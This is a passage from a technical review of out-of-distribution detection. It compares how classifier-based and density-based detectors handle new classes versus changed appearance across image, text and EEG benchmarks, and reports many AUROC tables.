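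*ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) reports that several published outlier sets are contaminated with training classes. ImageNet-O includes "pastry dough", although "dough" is a training class. Species, a set from outside ImageNet, includes a kind of agaric mushroom, and "agaric" is a training class. C-OOD includes "basin", which has no similarly named training class, but many of its photographs are indistinguishable from those of the training class "lakeside".

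A simple calculation shows the effect on a test. If a share c of the supposed outliers are really ID images, and they score like other ID images, a detector with a true AUROC of A will have a measured AUROC of

(1 − c) · A + c/2.

If 10% of the images labelled as outliers actually belong to training classes, a perfect detector gets an AUROC of 0.95 and a detector with a true AUROC of 0.90 gets 0.86, so the gap between them shrinks from 0.10 to 0.09. This contamination does more harm when the mislabelled images look unusual, because a detector then scores higher for flagging a training class by its appearance.

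Checking images by hand reduces the problem. For their CIFAR-10 tests, Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 images from TinyImageNet and 1,305 from Places365, a collection of scenes, because they overlapped with CIFAR classes. They took these exclusions from a 2021 paper, *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*. The paper also introduced UDG, a training method that uses example outliers. UDG did slightly better than the softmax score on near outliers for CIFAR-10, with an AUROC of 89.9% against 88.0%. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet it did much worse, at 74.3% against 83.3%, and the classifier's accuracy fell from 86.4% to 68.1%.

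### How ImageNet-OOD was built

Yang and colleagues wanted an outlier set with new classes but the same kind of photographs as ImageNet-1K. They started from ImageNet-21K and removed the training classes, along with every broader or narrower class. For example, they removed "frozen dessert" because it includes the training class "ice cream".

They also removed everything under "organism", because WordNet mixes biological categories with everyday ones. For example, WordNet does not link "herbivore" to "cattle", so their overlap would not show up in the hierarchy. The published class list still contains a few kinds of people, such as "astronaut" and "nurse", which WordNet also places under "organism".

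After these steps, 5,074 candidate classes remained. Comparing each one with all 1,000 training classes would have taken over five million checks, so Yang and colleagues considered only classes that share a direct parent with a training class, such as "oven" and "coffee maker" for "microwave". This left 2,874 candidates and 13,831 comparisons. They spent 20 hours looking at sample photographs and chose 1,000 classes that people can tell apart from the training classes. They wanted to avoid classes like "viola", which looks almost exactly like "violin".

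Further filtering removed classes such as "aqualung", whose photographs nearly all show a scuba diver, a training class. Yang and colleagues also checked the 1,000 images whose features were closest to those of ImageNet-1K photographs, and spent six hours on a final review. The finished set has 31,807 images in 637 classes, or about 50 per class.

ImageNet-OOD excludes organisms, but about 400 of the 1,000 training classes are animals. A score of 1 for animals and 0 for everything else would therefore have an AUROC of about 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.70, without using any information about which objects are new. Because of this side effect, which Yang and colleagues do not discuss, ImageNet-OOD controls for how people collected the photographs better than for what the photographs show.

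### Comparing changed appearance with new classes

Yang and colleagues tested nine detectors that work with an already trained classifier. Four of them use the logits: the softmax score, the largest logit, the energy score and Max-Cosine, which uses the angle between an image's features and each class's weights. The other five use the final features:

- Mahalanobis distance and KNN measure how far the features are from those of training images.
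- ViM combines the logits with the part of the features that varies little in training images.
- ReAct caps unusually large features.
- ASH-B removes most of the features and simplifies the rest.

In one experiment, Yang and colleagues compared new classes with ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, toys, cartoons and other renditions of 200 training classes. They matched the two sets by distance from the training data, because images farther away are generally easier to detect. To do this, they measured each image's distance to the nearest ImageNet-1K image, using features from a network trained without labels on a separate collection of photographs. They then divided each set into 100 groups by distance and measured the AUROC for each group.

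At similar distances, the energy score, ViM and ReAct detected renditions of familiar classes better than photographs of new ones. Yang and colleagues fitted a straight line to each set's results. For energy, the 95% confidence interval for the line's intercept was 0.850 to 0.874 on the renditions and 0.755 to 0.779 on the new classes. The intervals were also separate for ViM and ReAct, but they overlapped for the softmax score.

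The intercept describes images at distance zero, so it measures the gap at other distances only if the two lines have the same slope. The fitted lines are better evidence, and for energy and ViM they stay apart over the whole range of distances.

A single photograph of an ostrich shows the same effect. Every score Yang and colleagues tried ranked it as more in-distribution than 99% of ImageNet-OOD images. After they zoomed in on the bird, the classifier still recognised it with 98% confidence, and the softmax score still ranked it above 95% of those images. Energy ranked it above only 84%, and ViM and ReAct above about 61%.

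Yang and colleagues also ran detectors on five networks with random weights. An untrained network has no training distribution, so every AUROC should be about 0.5. The detectors instead tended to flag blurred images and accept noisy ones. The AUROC on ImageNet-OOD stayed near 0.5, which is good evidence that its photographs have much the same low-level statistics as those in ImageNet-1K.

With random weights, the detectors also tended to accept the renditions in ImageNet-R, whereas with a trained classifier they tended to reject them. A built-in bias therefore cannot explain the result of the matched comparison, which must come from the trained network's features.

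### Results for new classes and classifier errors

The main tests averaged results over 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet-1K. OpenImage-O, in the first column of results, is another set of images from new classes, taken from a source outside ImageNet. In the third column, sketches of training classes count as in-distribution images. The last column shows how well each detector finds the classifier's errors, which include every image from a new class.

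| Detector | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD | Sketches against ImageNet-OOD | Errors, with ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax score | 84.6% | 79.8% | 46.4% | 86.9% |
| Largest logit | 87.9% | 80.5% | 41.0% | 84.1% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 79.9% | 39.9% | 83.1% |
| Max-Cosine | 85.8% | 80.7% | 38.0% | 84.8% |
| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% | 31.8% | 82.5% |
| ASH-B | 90.1% | 79.5% | 41.8% | 81.0% |
| ReAct | 82.7% | 63.4% | 36.9% | 65.7% |
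| Mahalanobis | 76.0% | 64.8% | 30.7% | 65.9% |
| KNN | 76.0% | 59.3% | 26.3% | 55.0% |

ASH-B beats the softmax score by 5.5 points on OpenImage-O but loses by 0.3 on ImageNet-OOD, where no detector leads the softmax score by more than 0.9. Yang and colleagues tested ODIN separately on one network, and its lead over the softmax score shrank from 2.5 points on OpenImage-O to 0.9 on ImageNet-OOD.

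Yang and colleagues attribute the lost gains to differences in appearance. They looked at the images on which detectors disagreed most and found that ViM tended to flag pictures that look like textures, ASH-B tended to flag pictures containing text, and OpenImage-O had more pictures of an unusual kind. But ImageNet-OOD also differs from OpenImage-O in its classes, which Yang and colleagues chose from close relatives of the training classes. Such classes are probably harder to detect in any photograph, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of appearance from the effect of class similarity.

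The result is clearer for sketches, where every detector scores below 50%. All of them are therefore more likely to flag a sketch of a training class than a photograph of a new one. As a result, they reject many images that the classifier labels correctly. With a threshold that rejects 75% of ImageNet-OOD, the softmax score also rejects 18% of the correctly labelled ordinary photographs and 42% of the correctly labelled renditions. ViM rejects 22% of these photographs and 69% of these renditions.

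The largest logit beats the softmax score at finding new classes but loses at finding errors, although images from new classes count as outliers in both tests. The reason is how the two scores treat ID photographs that the classifier gets wrong. The AUROC for new classes is a weighted average:

AUROC = a · AUROC(correct ID) + (1 − a) · AUROC(incorrect ID),

where a is the classifier's accuracy and each term compares one group of ID images with the outliers. For the softmax score the two terms are 86.9% and 54.7%, and for the largest logit they are 86.3% and 61.8%. With an accuracy of 76%, the totals are 79.2% and 80.4%. The largest logit is slightly worse on photographs that the classifier gets right, so its whole advantage comes from accepting more of those it gets wrong.

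Yang and colleagues consider it a fault that the largest logit accepts more misclassified inputs. Under the label-disjoint definition, however, a misclassified photograph of a training class is still in-distribution, so a detector should accept it. The largest logit is therefore better by that definition, though it is a worse safety check on the classifier.

### Full-spectrum tests

A full-spectrum test counts changed images of training classes as ID inputs. The version in OpenOOD v1.5, by Zhang and colleagues, keeps the outliers of the standard ImageNet-1K test and adds three sets to the ID side: 10,000 corrupted photographs, the renditions in ImageNet-R, and ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs of the same classes.

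Near outliers here are the sets that are hardest to detect. The table shows three detectors on the same ResNet-50 classifier. GradNorm uses the size of a gradient in the last layer, and SHE compares an image's features with a stored pattern for each class.

| Detector | Near outliers, standard | Near outliers, full-spectrum | Far outliers, standard | Far outliers, full-spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
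| Softmax score | 76.0% | 60.8% | 85.2% | 72.3% |
| GradNorm | 73.0% | 62.7% | 90.3% | 83.5% |
| SHE | 73.8% | 61.2% | 90.9% | 83.0% |

Most detectors lost more than ten points on near outliers. The loss is larger for changed images alone, because about 45,000 of the 95,000 ID images are still ordinary photographs. The full-spectrum AUROC is a weighted average over ordinary and changed images, so the AUROC for changed images alone can be calculated from the table. Against near outliers, it is about 47% for the softmax score, 53% for GradNorm and 50% for SHE, so these detectors do about as well as chance at telling a changed image of a training class from a photograph of a similar new class.

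MOS, which sorts classes into groups and uses those groups to score images, had the smallest drop, from 72.9% to 66.2%. SHE had the best full-spectrum result on near outliers, 69.7%, with a classifier trained using AugMix, which randomly distorts training images. AugMix raised SHE's result by 8.5 points, perhaps because it makes the classifier rely less on details of appearance.

The benchmark's formal definition of an outlier does not match the full-spectrum test. Zhang and colleagues call a distribution of image-label pairs OOD if nearly all of its probability lies where the ID distribution has almost none. If the training data contain no sketches, sketches of cats meet this definition, because a sketch labeled "cat" never occurs in training. The full-spectrum test counts the same sketches as ID because "cat" is a training class, even though their appearance is new.

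### Changing both sides

In a full-spectrum test, only ID images have a changed appearance. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead applies the same corruption to ID images and outliers, as fog would, so the corruption doesn't help identify the outliers. The figures below are average AUROCs for an ImageNet classifier over five outlier sets, and the corrupted results are also averaged over 15 severe corruptions.

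| Detector | Clean images | Both sides corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax score | 86.9% | 72.8% |
| Energy | 85.5% | 76.2% |
| ODIN | 81.9% | 80.0% |
| KNN | 75.9% | 37.8% |
| ViM | 87.6% | 30.3% |
| Mahalanobis (one layer) | 80.6% | 26.3% |
| DART | 96.1% | 89.1% |

KNN, ViM and Mahalanobis distance compare an image with stored information about clean training images. On corrupted images they score far below chance, because they rank corrupted images from the training classes as more likely to be outliers than corrupted outliers. ViM has the best clean result of the older detectors in the table, so testing on clean images does not reveal this failure.

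DART, the method of Lee and colleagues, adapts to the images it receives. It divides each batch into probable ID images and probable outliers, keeps a running average of each group's features, and scores a new image by its relative distance from the two averages. In the main tests, half of every batch came from a single outlier set. DART therefore had unlabelled examples of the outliers it had to detect, an advantage most of the other detectors lacked.

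DART may also be partly separating datasets rather than classes. On corrupted images, its AUROC was between 93% and 99% on the four outlier sets from other collections, but only 66.6% on ImageNet-O, whose photographs come from ImageNet-21K. ImageNet-O is also hard because its creators selected images that fool a classifier. When Lee and colleagues mixed all five outlier sets in one stream, DART's AUROC fell to 68.1%.

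*Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) finds the same weakness in detectors built on CLIP. It counts photographs from ObjectNet as ID images. These photographs show familiar objects from unusual angles, partly hidden or against cluttered backgrounds. Most detectors do noticeably worse on them.

### Treating the two shifts as separate tasks

Wang, Vaze and Han argue in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) that a system may need to detect both new classes and changed appearance, with a separate test for each. A car's vision system trained to recognise cars in daylight should flag a bicycle as an unknown object. It should also detect nightfall, because it may recognise even familiar objects less reliably in the dark.

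The test for new classes used the Semantic Shift Benchmark, which takes easy and hard classes from ImageNet-21K. The test for changed appearance used corrupted photographs and renditions of training classes, and counted these as outliers.

| Score | New classes, easy | New classes, hard | Corrupted photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax score | 80.2% | 75.0% | 64.6% | 80.5% |
| Largest logit | 80.3% | 75.1% | 67.9% | 86.7% |
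| Energy | 79.8% | 75.0% | 68.1% | 87.0% |

The three scores are almost equal on new classes, but energy beats the softmax score by 6.5 points on renditions. This agrees with the results on ImageNet-OOD, which uses a different set of new classes. On a full-spectrum test, the same tendency to flag changed appearance produces false alarms.

Wang and colleagues also found that outlier exposure did not work as well on large datasets. On CIFAR-10, it raised the largest-logit score's average AUROC over six outlier sets from 94.4% to 98.6%. On the larger datasets, training with outliers from a collection of scenes lowered the average from 84.1% to 80.8% on new classes and from 77.3% to 71.2% on changed appearance. Using 15 million web images as the outliers lowered the new-class average further, to 71.1%.

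Their explanation is that outlier exposure helps when the training outliers resemble the test outliers. Detection got worse as the distance between the two sets increased, on both distance measures they tried. Suitable outliers are fairly easy to find for CIFAR-10, but no collection they tried covered the variety of changes possible for ImageNet.

Wang and colleagues propose outlier-aware accuracy, which combines detection with classification. For changed images of training classes, it uses the same rule as Averly and Chao, under which a detector should accept the images that the classifier labels correctly and flag the rest. Averaged over all thresholds, outlier-aware accuracy was 0.661 for the softmax score, 0.658 for the largest logit and 0.655 for energy. The differences are tiny, but the three scores rank in the opposite order for detecting renditions.

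### Where a new class begins

All these tests need a rule for what counts as a new class. Yang and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained to tell dogs from vehicles. It may have learned to tell animals from vehicles, since nothing in training requires a narrower distinction. A cat is a new class if the training class is "dog" but only a change in appearance if the class is "animal", even though the training images and the two outputs are the same in both cases.

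To avoid such cases, Yang and colleagues widened each ImageNet-1K class as far as the hierarchy allowed without overlapping other training classes, then excluded outliers that fell within the wider classes. This makes the remaining outliers less disputable but also removes some borderline cases a deployed system is likely to encounter.

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compare deciding whether an image is an outlier to the sorites paradox, which asks how many grains one can remove from a heap of sand before it stops being a heap. They note that an "African bush elephant" can count as an outlier when "African elephant" is a training class. A photograph labelled "athlete" may also show a T-shirt, which is a training class. They therefore measure how far each image is from the training data instead of classifying it as an outlier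 or not.

Long and colleagues' benchmark, IS-OOD, splits an image's CLIP features into one half for class and one half for appearance. CLIP represents text and images in the same space, so they could learn the split from short texts. They wrote descriptions that differ only in the object or only in the style, then trained a rotation of the features that puts object differences in one half and style differences in the other. For each half, they measured an image's distance from nearby ImageNet-1K images and divided the distances into eight levels. The two sets of levels form an 8 × 8 grid containing 11.6 million ImageNet-21K images.

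The split works fairly well. With only the class half of the features, CLIP labelled 67.5% of ImageNet-1K images correctly, compared with 70.1% with all of them. With only the appearance half, it labelled 7.3% correctly, well above the 0.1% expected by chance, so that half still contains some information about class.

In the grid, the two shifts are closely linked, even within one collection. Only 0.07% of images at the lowest level of semantic shift are in the upper four levels of covariate shift, compared with 62% of those at the highest level of semantic shift. The imperfect split may explain part of this link, but taking all the images from one source does not guarantee that new classes look like the old ones.

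For most of the eight detectors that Long and colleagues tested, AUROC rose by nearly 40 points from the lowest semantic level to the highest. For the softmax score, each additional semantic level raised AUROC by an average of 5.6 points, while each additional level of covariate shift lowered it by 2.0. GradNorm gained only 1.3 points per semantic level. Long and colleagues conclude that semantic shift is the main influence on most detectors. This conclusion seems to contradict the results on ImageNet-OOD.

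The results conflict less than they seem to, because the photographs in ImageNet-21K vary only moderately in style, whereas Yang and colleagues used paintings, toys and sketches. Long and colleagues generated images in 51 styles, including paper cut-outs and stained glass, and found that larger changes in style made outliers easier for many methods to detect. For Mahalanobis distance, each level of style added 2.9 points and each level of class added 2.7. Moderate changes in style seem to obscure the object, while drastic ones seem to give detectors another difference to pick up.

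The levels also have no common unit, so a one-level change in class may not be as large as a one-level change in appearance. ImageNet-21K contains the ImageNet-1K classes, and IS-OOD sorts images by distance rather than by label. Its lowest semantic levels can therefore include training classes, on which an ideal detector would score about 50%. Part of the 40-point rise may come from the smaller share of such images at higher levels.

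Familiar parts in a new arrangement are another unclear case. Liu and colleagues generated pictures of familiar objects with a part in an impossible position, such as a cup with its handle inside, and counted them as outliers. Most people would probably still call that object a cup, so whether it belongs to a new class is debatable. Liu and colleagues' detector, CoOD, checks both an object's parts and how they fit together. It reached an AUROC of 94.2% on these pictures, compared with 54.5% for a standard CLIP-based score.

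In a second test, Liu and colleagues used ImageNet classes that share similar parts in different arrangements. CoOD's AUROC was 75.4%, against 68.8% for the standard score. CoOD may have scored higher on the generated objects because they are stranger, but some of the higher score may also come from traces left by the image generator rather than from the arrangement of the parts. Long and colleagues found that detectors can respond to such traces even when an image's class and style are familiar.

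## Direct comparisons of the two approaches

Most studies of outlier detection compare detectors within one family. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, by Arora and colleagues, is the most carefully controlled test of both families on the same data. They used the simplest score from each family and two models of nearly the same size, and sorted their test sets by the kind of shift.

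### Why the two scores should differ

Arora and colleagues divide an input into semantic features s, which depend on the label, and independent background features b, which do not. A change in b alone does not affect an ideal classifier, but it does change the density:

log p(x) = log p(s) + log p(b).

A change in s affects both, but the density sometimes does worse because log p(x) adds up all the features, and ordinary variation in b can hide the change.

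The test of this used artificial data, for which the ideal classifier and the true density were known. Each input is a list of 200 numbers with variance 1. In one version, 40 of the numbers are semantic, with an average of +1 in one class and −1 in the other, and the other 160 are background, with an average of 0. The semantic shift replaced some of the semantic features with others, while the background shift moved every background feature by the same amount, α.

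To estimate the size of the effect roughly, suppose outliers keep 20 of the 40 semantic features, and the other 20 move to positions that used to be background. The classifier adds up only the original 40 positions. Its log-odds for the correct class average 80 on ID inputs and 40 on these outliers, with a standard deviation of about 13, so its AUROC is about 99%. The density depends on the squared distance to the nearest class centre, which rises from about 200 to 240. That distance varies by 20 or more even among ID inputs, so the density's AUROC is about 90%.

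A background shift of α = 0.5 also adds 40 to the squared distance (160 × 0.25). The density's AUROC is again about 90%, but the classifier's is exactly 50%. If only 20 of the 200 features are background, the same shift adds only 5, and the density's AUROC falls to about 57%. A density-based detector can therefore miss a background shift that is small compared with everything else that varies.

### Fourteen pairs of text datasets

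For real text, Arora and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa (110 million parameters) as a classifier and used its maximum softmax probability to detect outliers. They also fine-tuned GPT-2 (117 million parameters) to predict the training text and used its perplexity, which is high when the average token is improbable.

Two of the 14 pairs test new classes, and the softmax score had a higher AUROC than perplexity on both. One pair used a collection of HuffPost articles, with the five most common topics as ID and the other 36 as outliers. The softmax score reached 78.9% and perplexity 60.2%. The other pair used DBPedia, a set of Wikipedia descriptions, with four of the 14 classes as ID and the other ten as outliers. The softmax score reached 88.8% and perplexity 75.4%. Two pairs are limited evidence, and the DBPedia result depends on the metric, because perplexity had the lower rate of false alarms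 when both detectors caught 95% of outliers.

The other 12 pairs keep the task but change the source of the text. SST-2 contains short film reviews, IMDB contains long ones, and Yelp contains reviews of businesses. For SNLI, MNLI and RTE, the classifier has to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

| ID data | Outliers | Perplexity AUROC | Softmax AUROC | Accuracy on ID data | Accuracy on outliers |
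|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | IMDB | 97.9% | 66.2% | 93.8% | 92.0% |
| SST-2 | Yelp | 98.7% | 57.5% | 93.8% | 94.4% |
| IMDB | SST-2 | 96.9% | 82.6% | 95.5% | 89.2% |
| IMDB | Yelp | 77.9% | 67.1% | 95.5% | 95.4% |
| Yelp | SST-2 | 98.9% | 85.9% | 98.2% | 88.9% |
| Yelp | IMDB | 86.6% | 61.8% | 98.2% | 93.2% |
| SNLI | RTE | 94.6% | 78.7% | 90.1% | 67.5% |
| SNLI | MNLI | 96.7% | 75.6% | 90.1% | 77.9% |
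| RTE | SNLI | 81.2% | 45.1% | 75.1% | 82.0% |
| RTE | MNLI | 81.4% | 55.5% | 75.1% | 77.3% |
| MNLI | SNLI | 75.7% | 56.1% | 84.8% | 80.4% |
| MNLI | RTE | 68.0% | 76.5% | 84.8% | 76.5% |

Perplexity did better in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The exception is MNLI against RTE. MNLI takes its sentences from ten genres, so a language model trained on it may assign fairly high probability to most RTE text, which would also explain why perplexity's two lowest scores are both for MNLI. Arora and colleagues do not explain these results.

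They also trained models on one MNLI genre, such as fiction or telephone conversations, and used another as outliers. Perplexity detected the outliers better than the softmax score in all 20 comparisons, with AUROCs of 61% to 93% versus 45% to 59%. The classifier's accuracy never fell by more than 6.4 points, and in seven cases it rose.

The accuracy columns help explain the softmax results. In five of the 12 pairs, the classifier was more accurate on the outliers or less than two points worse. The softmax score's average AUROC was 58% on those five pairs and 74% on the other seven. Perplexity averaged 87% on the five and 88% on the seven, so it detected the new source about equally well in both groups.

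All 12 sets have familiar labels, so under the label-disjoint definition a detector should accept them, and the ideal AUROC is 50%. The softmax score had the AUROC closer to 50% on 11 of the 12 pairs, and perplexity did on the other.

### Sets on which both scores did poorly

Arora and colleagues also tested eight challenge sets, which other researchers built to expose weaknesses in classifiers. One contains film reviews that people edited slightly to reverse the verdict. The other seven contain sentence pairs, and for these the ID data is MNLI.

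| Challenge set | Shift, as Arora and colleagues classify it | Perplexity | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews with the verdict reversed | Semantic | 53.5% | 63.7% |
| HANS (template sentences with high overlap) | Background | 98.3% | 55.0% |
| "and false is not true" added | Background | 44.5% | 60.5% |
| "and true is true" added once | Background | 42.4% | 61.7% |
| "and true is true" added five times | Background | 19.6% | 51.6% |
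| Spelling errors | Background | 43.9% | 57.7% |
| A word replaced by its opposite | Semantic | 4.5% | 55.3% |
| Reasoning about numbers | Semantic | 27.5% | 75.8% |

The softmax score won seven of the eight, including four of the five background shifts, so the pattern from the 12 pairs did not hold here. But its lead means little because most of its results were close to chance. Classifiers often assume that one sentence follows from another if the two share many words, and HANS targets this shortcut. A classifier that relies on it gives wrong answers with high confidence.

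Perplexity failed for a different reason. Repeated phrases are easy to predict, so the language model gave many of these outliers a higher probability than the ID text. Image models show the same reversal for house numbers. The split into s and b predicts that a background shift will change p(x), but not that p(x) will fall.

The word "semantic" also has a looser meaning in this table, where none of the eight sets contains a new class. A review with its verdict reversed is still either positive or negative, and a sentence pair built from opposites is still a contradiction, which is one of MNLI's labels.

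### Later tests on text

The 2021 models are tiny by current standards, and AUROCs depend on model size, so the 2021 figures are not a guide to how today's models would score. When Arora and colleagues repeated one test of each kind with models about three times as large, the gap between the classifier and the language model on IMDB against Yelp nearly disappeared. They suspect that the larger classifier had kept some background features. Results on new classes hardly changed. The argument about ideal classifiers and densities does not depend on size.

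Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features*, repeated the comparison with models of the same size. They used four pairs with a changed background, including toxic comments from two different websites, and four with new classes. They also added detectors that measure distance between features:

| Score | Changed background | New classes |
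|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 65.5% | 77.8% |
| Perplexity | 74.3% | 61.0% |
| Mahalanobis distance, fine-tuned features | 72.3% | 88.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance, pretrained features | 93.3% | 74.2% |

The first two rows confirm the 2021 pattern. The last two show that the same formula can be good at either task, depending on where its features come from. RoBERTa's features describe text in general before fine-tuning, but fine-tuning on labelled data separates the classes and discards much of the other information.

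Chen and colleagues found evidence for this by periodically testing a classifier's features while training it on SST-2. They measured how well the features predicted a sentence's length and whether two neighbouring words were swapped. Performance on both tests fell during training, as did the detector's AUROC on IMDB, whose reviews average 230 tokens, compared with 19 for SST-2. The best of the training methods that preserve more of the original features lowered the share of changed-background outliers accepted from 81% to 60%. The pretrained model without further training accepted only 30%.

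Chen and colleagues' own detector, GNOME, combines the distances from both sets of features. On average across the eight pairs, the share of outliers it accepted was about 8 percentage points lower than for the best earlier method. GNOME is meant for users who do not know which shift to expect, and they do not present it as the best detector for either shift.

The nearest thing to a repetition with larger models is by Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*. They used Llama 2 and Mistral, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, and compared the likelihood under a fine-tuned model with a ratio:

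S(x) = p_pretrained(x) / p_fine-tuned(x).

Using the pretrained model as the outlier distribution assumes that outliers are ordinary language from outside the fine-tuning data. The table shows results for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters on new classes of request to a digital assistant. The last column gives results for a 2021 method that applies Mahalanobis distance to a classifier's features.

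| Dataset | Likelihood | Ratio | With class labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD | 96.0% | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| SNIPS | 91.2% | 99.3% | 97.8% |
| CLINC150 | 82.1% | 91.7% | 98.2% |

The detector that uses labels outperformed the plain likelihood on all three datasets (CLINC150, ROSTD and SNIPS), consistent with the 2021 pattern. The likelihood ratio closed most of the gap and outperformed the label-based detector on SNIPS. Zhang and colleagues suggest that labels help most on CLINC150 because it has 150 training classes, compared with 13 for ROSTD and five for SNIPS.

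In the same study, likelihood failed severely with newsgroup posts as ID data and SST-2 reviews as outliers, with an AUROC of 0.8% compared with 100% for the ratio. The posts have lower total probability because they are much longer than the reviews. Arora and colleagues saw nearly the same failure on IMDB against SST-2 when they did not average over tokens.

The ratio did worse than the likelihood on spam text messages, scoring 86.6% compared with 96.0%. Zhang and colleagues point out that spammers often misspell words to get past filters. Such messages are improbable under both models, so the pretrained model is a poor proxy for their distribution.

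*How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2023) tested common detectors on LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters and found that a simple cosine distance between features worked best. This agrees with Chen and colleagues' finding that features can be more useful than either the softmax score or perplexity. The LLaMA experiments do not show how large models handle a pure background shift, because the outliers came from other datasets and differed from the newsgroup posts in topic, task and length together.

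Perplexity belongs with the density-based scores when it measures p(x), but it can also measure p(y|x), which makes it the counterpart of a softmax score. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (2022) examined the perplexity of the output given the input in summarisation and translation models. ID and outlier scores overlapped heavily, and a summariser trained on one collection of news articles gave lower perplexity on articles from another collection than on articles from its own.

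### Corrupted photographs

*Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues, 2024) defines semantic and covariate shift without labels. A blur filter separates each image into a smooth part, x_L, and the remaining fine detail, x_H. Semantic shift changes the distribution of x_L but leaves the relation between detail and smooth part, p(x_H|x_L), roughly the same, and covariate shift does the reverse.

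This lets a model measure covariate shift directly, but it fits some cases badly. For example, lowering a photograph's contrast, one of the corruptions tested, changes the smooth part of the image as well as the detail.

Their detector, CovariateFlow, is a normalizing flow that models p(x_H|x_L). For each image, they computed the log-likelihood and the size of its gradient with respect to the image. They measured how many standard deviations each value was from its training average, in either direction, and added the two distances. The outliers were corrupted versions of the ID test images, with 19 corruptions for CIFAR-10 and 15 for a 200-class subset of ImageNet, each at five levels of severity.

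| CovariateFlow score | Severe noise | Severe blur | Severe loss of contrast | All CIFAR-10 corruptions | All ImageNet corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 100.0% | 4.4% | 0.5% | 58.3% | 25.5% |
| Gradient size | 0.1% | 89.5% | 91.1% | 45.5% | 61.8% |
| Combined | 99.8% | 89.4% | 95.9% | 74.9% | 72.3% |

The first three columns are for CIFAR-10. Noise lowers an image's likelihood, while blur and low contrast raise it, which is another case of the likelihood reversal. Combining the likelihood with the gradient works because their mistakes are opposite.

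Mild corruptions remained difficult to detect. At the lowest severity, the combined score reached 50.1% on blur and 55.3% on contrast. GLOW with the same combined score averaged 69.3% on CIFAR-10, so more of the improvement over plain likelihood comes from the combined score than from the new model.

Viviers and colleagues tested no classifier-based detector, so their results cannot show which family is better at finding changed appearance. They do limit how far the 2021 result extends, because although a density model responds to background shift, it can need a different score to detect that shift well.

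### Hybrid detectors

If each family is better at one kind of shift, it makes sense to build one model that computes both p(y|x) and p(x). *HYBOOD* (Lee, Ahn and Choe, 2025) does this with a GLOW-like flow, which turns an image x into features z and gives p(x), and a small classifier, which uses averages of z to give p(y|x). The product of p(x) and p(y|x) is the joint density p(x, y). A weight in the training loss sets the balance between the flow and the classifier.

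Their definitions are close to the ones Arora and colleagues use. Under covariate shift, p(x) changes and p(y|x) stays fixed, while under semantic shift both change. They trained one model on handwritten digits and tested it on corrupted digits (covariate shift) and pictures of clothing (semantic shift). They trained another on CIFAR-10 and tested it on corrupted CIFAR-10 images (covariate shift) and pictures of house numbers (semantic shift).

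Lee and colleagues plotted the distribution of log p(x) for each group of images. Clothing was clearly separate from ordinary digits, but house numbers were only partly separate from CIFAR-10 photographs. Digits under fog, random noise or stripes lay even further from ordinary digits than clothing did. A threshold on p(x) that flagged the clothing would therefore also flag foggy digits, whose classes are familiar. This is consistent with the feature split.

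Lee and colleagues also ranked the corruptions by difficulty, using the sum of each corruption's ranks on three measures. Two measures compared the flow's features for training and test images, and the third measured image complexity. Random noise ranked first for CIFAR-10 and fog ranked first for digits. The classifier did worst on the corruptions at the top of the CIFAR-10 ranking. A model of the inputs can therefore help predict classification errors, at least for whole groups of images.

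HYBOOD does not test whether combining the two families improves detection. Its detector uses only p(x), and Lee and colleagues report neither an AUROC nor a comparison with a softmax score. A user would also give up a great deal of accuracy to get both class predictions and p(x) from one network. The shared model's F1 score, an average of precision and recall, was 0.68 on CIFAR-10, while the ordinary classifier that Liu and colleagues used for the energy score was about 95% accurate.

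Other hybrids keep the two parts more separate. Lee and colleagues describe one from 2020 that updates the flow and the classifier in turn, and one from 2022 that trains each with its own gradients. Mundt, Pliushch and colleagues (2019), in *Open Set Recognition Through Deep Neural Network Uncertainty*, found that a generative approach recognised unknown classes better than purely discriminative models did, which contradicts the 2021 pattern for new classes. But their approach used a generative classifier, which also learned from class labels, so perplexity's weakness on new classes may come more from training without labels than from modelling the inputs.

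### Brain recordings

The largest recent comparison is *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (Bomatter and Gouk, 2026). An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Bomatter and Gouk used the input-distribution definition because they think a detector should protect against failure under any kind of shift.

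Bomatter and Gouk used two EEG datasets. TUAB has recordings from over 2,300 participants, which neurologists had marked as normal or abnormal. CAUEEG has 1,122 participants, labelled as having dementia, mild impairment or neither. For each dataset, Bomatter and Gouk trained a classifier on labelled two-second segments and a flow on two-second segments without labels. They created outliers by altering the test recordings in ways that can happen by accident, such as using the wrong sampling rate or plugging electrodes into the wrong sockets. Each outlier therefore has an unaltered version with the same patient and diagnosis.

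The table gives AUROCs on TUAB for the most severe version of each change. The three options for the reference scheme have no order of severity, so the table includes one of them. The last row averages all 15 settings.

| Change | Softmax | Mahalanobis | Likelihood | Typicality | SITN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling rate doubled | 0.383 | 0.654 | 0.143 | 0.816 | 0.989 |
| All channels shuffled | 0.526 | 0.775 | 0.823 | 0.726 | 0.942 |
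| Different reference scheme (bipolar) | 0.752 | 0.786 | 0.940 | 0.919 | 0.996 |
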